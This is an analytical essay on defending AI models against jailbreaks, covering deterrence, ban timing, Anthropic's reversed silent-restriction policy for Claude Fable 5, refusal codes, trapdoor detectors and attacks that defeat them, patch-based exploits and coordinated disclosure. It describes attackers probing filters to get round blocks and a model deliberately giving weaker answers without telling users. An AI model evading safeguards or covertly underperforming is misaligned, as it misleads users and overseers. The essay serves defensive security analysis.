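The defender now notices 83% of attacks instead of 67%, but the chance of an attack in each period has risen from 43% to 67%. Baliga and colleagues chose numbers that put the defender's confidence in A's guilt just above the limit, so a small change was enough to push it below. The example proves that better detection can weaken deterrence, but doesn't show how often this happens.

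Stronger evidence can also backfire when there is only one possible attacker. In another example, the defender discovers a piece of code that appears in some of the attacker's programs and proves who wrote them. When the code is missing, the defender is more likely to suspect a false alarm and punishes less often, so the attacker acts on a third of opportunities instead of a quarter.

These results concern punishment, but detection also helps defenders in other ways. Detecting a jailbreak lets an operator filter it, which reduces its stealth and value. For an AI company, this benefit will often outweigh any loss of deterrence. The risk of losing deterrence is greater when repair is slow and the company relies on bans. For instance, if a detector flags more of a reseller's traffic without showing which customer sent it, the company could be unsure whom to ban.

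Several real incidents fit the idea that attackers hide behind more obvious suspects. US officials say that Russian military hackers used North Korean network addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers also reportedly used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East. In the model, an attacker prefers to imitate someone who is already active and easy to identify, because the defender will more readily believe that person is guilty. Defenders can also misidentify an attacker by chance. In 1998, US investigators initially blamed Iraq for break-ins at military networks that three teenagers had carried out.

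Baliga and colleagues use these incidents as illustrations and don't measure whether attacks by one group lead others to attack more, which is the model's central prediction. The theory also assumes that attackers have some idea of how well the defender can detect and identify them. Governments may learn this about each other over many years, but someone trying a jailbreak from a new account probably knows very little about the operator's methods.

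Punishment deters attackers only if it hurts them. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit to a policy in advance should focus on the attackers it can deter most easily, who may not be the most aggressive. For an AI company, the easiest to deter are probably customers with verified identities and a business that depends on access, rather than resellers with spare accounts.

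## How openly to respond

Attackers can't react to detection until they know about it, and the defender has some control over when they find out. An attacker who gets a refusal learns that the defender has noticed something. By changing one part of the request at a time, they can work out what caused the block and find a way around it. If the defender keeps quiet, the attacker learns less, but an honest user flagged by mistake can't tell what went wrong.

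### Four ways to respond

| Response | What the attacker learns | What happens to a user flagged by mistake | When it suits the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate visible block | Which request failed | They see the block and can reword the request or complain | One success could do serious harm, or mistakes are common |
| Delayed action | That the operator detected something earlier | They keep the service, then lose it for reasons that are hard to reconstruct | Each success does little harm, and many attackers share a tool |
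| Silent restriction | Nothing, unless they notice worse answers | They get a worse answer and may rely on it | Mistakes are very rare and cost little |
| Continued observation | Nothing | The service doesn't change, but staff may read their conversations | Harm is low, and the defender needs to learn the method or find more accounts |

Suppose a group runs 100 accounts that each get two harmful answers a day, and the operator has linked 10 of them. If the operator bans those 10 now, the group changes its habits and the operator needs another 30 days to find the rest. The other 90 accounts get 90 × 2 × 30 = 5,400 answers in that time. If the operator instead watches for 10 more days and finds all 100 accounts, the group gets 100 × 2 × 10 = 2,000 answers before the operator bans them together. In this example, waiting results in fewer harmful answers as long as it takes less than 27 days.

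That calculation treats every answer as equally harmful and assumes that the group has no spare accounts. If a single answer could help someone build a weapon, the operator should block it immediately, even if this warns the group.

### Ban waves in online games

Companies that run online games often delay bans for cheating. They record which accounts use a cheating program, then ban them all on the same day. If they banned each account within minutes, the program's seller could test every new version on a spare account and learn which changes avoided detection. In May 2015, Blizzard suspended a reported 100,000 or more *World of Warcraft* accounts in one wave for using software that played the game automatically.

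A wave of that size shows that a defender can identify many users of a tool before they realise it has been detected. It doesn't show that delaying bans reduces cheating overall, because nobody ran the same game with immediate bans for comparison. Honest players also had to put up with the cheating until the bans came.

The method may deter people who cheat in games more than people who jailbreak language models. A player who loses an account may lose years of progress, while someone using a new chatbot account loses very little. Waiting also does less harm in a game than in fraud or hacking.

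### Britain's radar-confusing strips

During the Second World War, British researchers found that aircraft could drop strips of metal foil to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. The strips, codenamed Window, were ready for use in 1942. British leaders held them back for more than a year, largely because they feared that German bombers would then use the same method against Britain's radar.

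British bombers first dropped the strips on the night of 24 July 1943, during a raid on Hamburg. The British lost 12 of about 790 aircraft, or 1.5%, well below the usual rate for such raids. But German researchers had already discovered the technique, and German leaders had kept it secret for the same reason.

Britain was therefore hiding the idea from an enemy that already had it, while losing aircraft that the strips might have saved. Using them in 1942 would not necessarily have been better, because seeing them used might have persuaded Germany to use its own version sooner, and Britain improved its radar during the delay.

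Window was also an attack on radar, so the case is closer to the earlier model of when to use a secret attack than to a decision about blocking one. Anyone could pick up a strip from the ground and copy it, whereas an attacker can't download a hosted model's filter. The comparison fits better when a defender is deciding whether to publish a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models. In that case, secrecy protects those companies only from attackers who don't already know the technique.

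### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In June 2026, Anthropic tried silent restriction on Claude Fable 5 and abandoned it within days. The company wanted to stop people from using the model to develop competing frontier models, for example by designing the systems that train them. This use broke Anthropic's terms but wasn't necessarily an adversarial attack.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original policy from Fable 5's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. When Anthropic's software detected such a request, Fable 5 would still reply, but less effectively. Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

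The policy was public, though it took up one paragraph in a 319-page document. Users would not know when Anthropic had applied the policy to them, so they could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. By contrast, Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology already notified users and passed their requests to a weaker model.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several objections:

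- Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". He said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.
- Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He expected this to advance the frontier anyway and increase the imbalance of power.
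- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the restriction would hold back AI work on diseases such as cancer.

Howard's and Neyshabur's objections would also apply to a visible block, because they concern who gets to use the model. Lambert and Ball objected to the secrecy as well. Willison thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of restrictions.

Anthropic announced on 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company said this had been "the wrong tradeoff"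 and apologised.

Anthropic's reasoning about probing is sound, but outsiders had no way to check its claim about false positives. Silent restriction also makes mistakes harder to correct, because users don't report a block they can't see. The episode doesn't show how well a hidden safeguard works against attackers, because Anthropic published no measurements of this and replaced the safeguard within a week of the model becoming available.

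### The new notices and refusal codes

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the switch on 11 June. Flagged requests about frontier AI development now go to an Opus model, as flagged cybersecurity requests already did. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic still restricts some of these requests, so the change gave the company's critics only part of what they wanted.

In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. If they turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads. A user may therefore trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, and the notice at least gives them a reason to look at that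 material. Users can also report blocks they think are wrong.

Software developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal unless they have set up a switch to another model. The refusal usually includes a code for the policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five:

| Code | Subject | Charged if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with cyberattacks | No |
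| bio | Help with biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other prohibited uses | No |

These codes are a compromise between openness and secrecy because they show honest developers which policy caused a refusal without showing attackers which words triggered it. Attackers can still reword a request and try again, but Anthropic charges for early refusals in three categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. This puts a price on some flagged queries, similar to the price in the study of stealthy image attacks. Uncharged refusals still count towards a customer's rate limit.

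Anthropic charges for refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, because honest users also pay when their requests are refused by mistake. As of September 2026, these categories included frontier AI development. If the measurement for that category is right, Anthropic needed at most three months to make a visible safeguard fairly precise. It could perhaps have avoided the hidden version by delaying the release or accepting more false positives at first.

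### Traps inside a model

A defender can also plant a weakness for attackers to find. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, call such a weakness a trapdoor and use it to detect evasion attacks on image classifiers. Their defence has four steps:

1. The defender chooses a label to protect and trains the model to give that label to any image containing a particular faint pattern, such as a small square in one corner.
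2. The defender records the model's average internal activity on images with the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
3. An attacker who looks for a small change that produces the protected label tends to find one that affects the model in the same way as the pattern, because the training has made this the easiest route.
4. A detector compares the model's internal activity on each new image with the signature, and flags the image if the two are similar enough.

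In symbols, the detector flags an image *x* when:

cos(*g*(*x*), *S*) > *φ*

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of numbers that describes the model's internal activity, *S* is the signature and *φ* is the threshold. The cosine is close to 1 when *g*(*x*) and *S* point in nearly the same direction. Unlike a filter trained on observed attacks, this detector doesn't need an example of an attack. The planting method is the one attackers use to poison a model, but the defender knows the trigger.

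Shan and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. The trapdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.04%. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught between 94% and 100% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, which is far too high for automatic bans. At a false positive rate of 2%, it still caught at least 88.3%.

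These detection rates apply to attackers who don't know about the trapdoors. Before publication, the researchers gave their code to Nicholas Carlini, who specialises in breaking such defences. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reports that the basic version caught none of his attacks, even at a false positive rate of 10%. Breaking it took him two and a half hours from when he first looked at the code. He also beat the defence without knowing the signature, so keeping the signature secret would not have helped.

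Shan and colleagues then added randomness and extra layers to the detector, and acknowledged in their paper that attacks designed for trapdoors weaken the defence. Carlini did not test the amended version. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) described successful attacks on a version that ignored a random sample of the model's internal signals. The defence's developers confirmed that the attacks evaded their detector.

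A trapdoor may still catch attackers who reuse standard methods. It is more useful if the operator responds quietly, since an immediate block could reveal that the weakness was a trap. If attackers discover the trapdoor, Shan and colleagues suggest replacing both it and the detector.

### What a patch reveals

When a software company fixes a flaw, it has to send the new version to its customers. Attackers receive it too, and can compare it with the old version to find out what changed. If the new version checks for a dangerous input, the old version probably fails to reject it.

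In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues partly automated the work of turning a patch into an exploit. They produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from the patches alone, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. For some of the flaws, they knew of no published exploit. It took about 24 hours for 80% of Windows computers to check for a new patch. If the computers checked at a steady rate, about 97% would still be exposed to an attacker who had an exploit after one hour.

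Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) calls the paper by Brumley and colleagues overstated, because turning a patch into a fully working exploit takes many steps and their software automated only one, in certain cases. Brumley and colleagues defined exploits broadly enough to include inputs that merely crash a program, covered only flaws that a vendor fixes by adding a check, and did not claim that their method always works. But they argued that defenders should assume attackers are capable, and so treat anyone who has a patch as having an exploit.

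Language models can now help with the steps that remained manual. In April 2025, the security researcher Matt Keeley used them to compare the patched and unpatched code of a server program, and produced a working exploit before anyone had published one. Models have improved since then. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that attackers will need weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, although the tests don't measure that time and a single case can't establish what is typical.

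Suppose owners patch half of the remaining unpatched computers each week. If attackers need two weeks to build an exploit, 25% of the computers are still exposed when they finish. If they need one day, 91% are. Faster exploit development can therefore do a lot of damage even if owners patch as quickly as before.

An input filter on a hosted model reveals less to attackers than a software patch does, because they can study the filter only by sending it requests. However, when a downloadable model is updated, attackers can compare the old and new weights, and updates to the software around an agent carry the same risk as other software patches.

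### Coordinated disclosure

Errata Security recalls that people who found flaws used to publish everything, often with code that demonstrated the attack. This angered software users, because attackers could strike before they had time to install a patch. Coordinated disclosure delays publication to give defenders a head start:

1. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the vendor.
2. The vendor confirms it, prepares a repair and warns other companies whose products share the flaw.
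3. The vendor releases the repair with enough information for owners to understand its urgency.
4. The finder publishes the technical details after owners have had time to install it.

A deadline stops the vendor from delaying a patch forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details. That extra month protects fewer people if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch in a day. Vendors then have more reason to send a patch to everyone at once, which is why Brumley and colleagues criticised staggered releases.

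The main difficulty with a jailbreak is that several companies may have to fix the same weakness, and some will take longer than others. Suppose three companies need 2, 10 and 60 days. If the first publishes the technique as soon as its own filter is ready, the other two companies' customers are exposed to a public attack for 8 and 58 days. If everyone waits for the slowest company, its customers spend 60 days unaware of the risk. The finder could instead announce on day 2 that some models have a serious weakness, and withhold the technique until day 60 or an agreed deadline.

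The case for delaying publication is strongest when few attackers know the technique, a fix is close and users can do little to protect themselves. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons may meet all three conditions, and publishing it early would mostly benefit attackers.

Publication is more useful when attackers probably know the technique already, or when a developer ignores private reports. Customers can then switch products or limit what an agent is allowed to do. Openness also exposes repairs that don't work. The developers of the trapdoor defence shared their code, which allowed Carlini to break the defence and allowed them to amend it before publication.

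Some copies of a downloadable model will never receive the fix, so a researcher who waited until every copy was safe would never publish. Researchers can instead report which models are vulnerable and leave out the details an attacker would need, as FAR.AI did.
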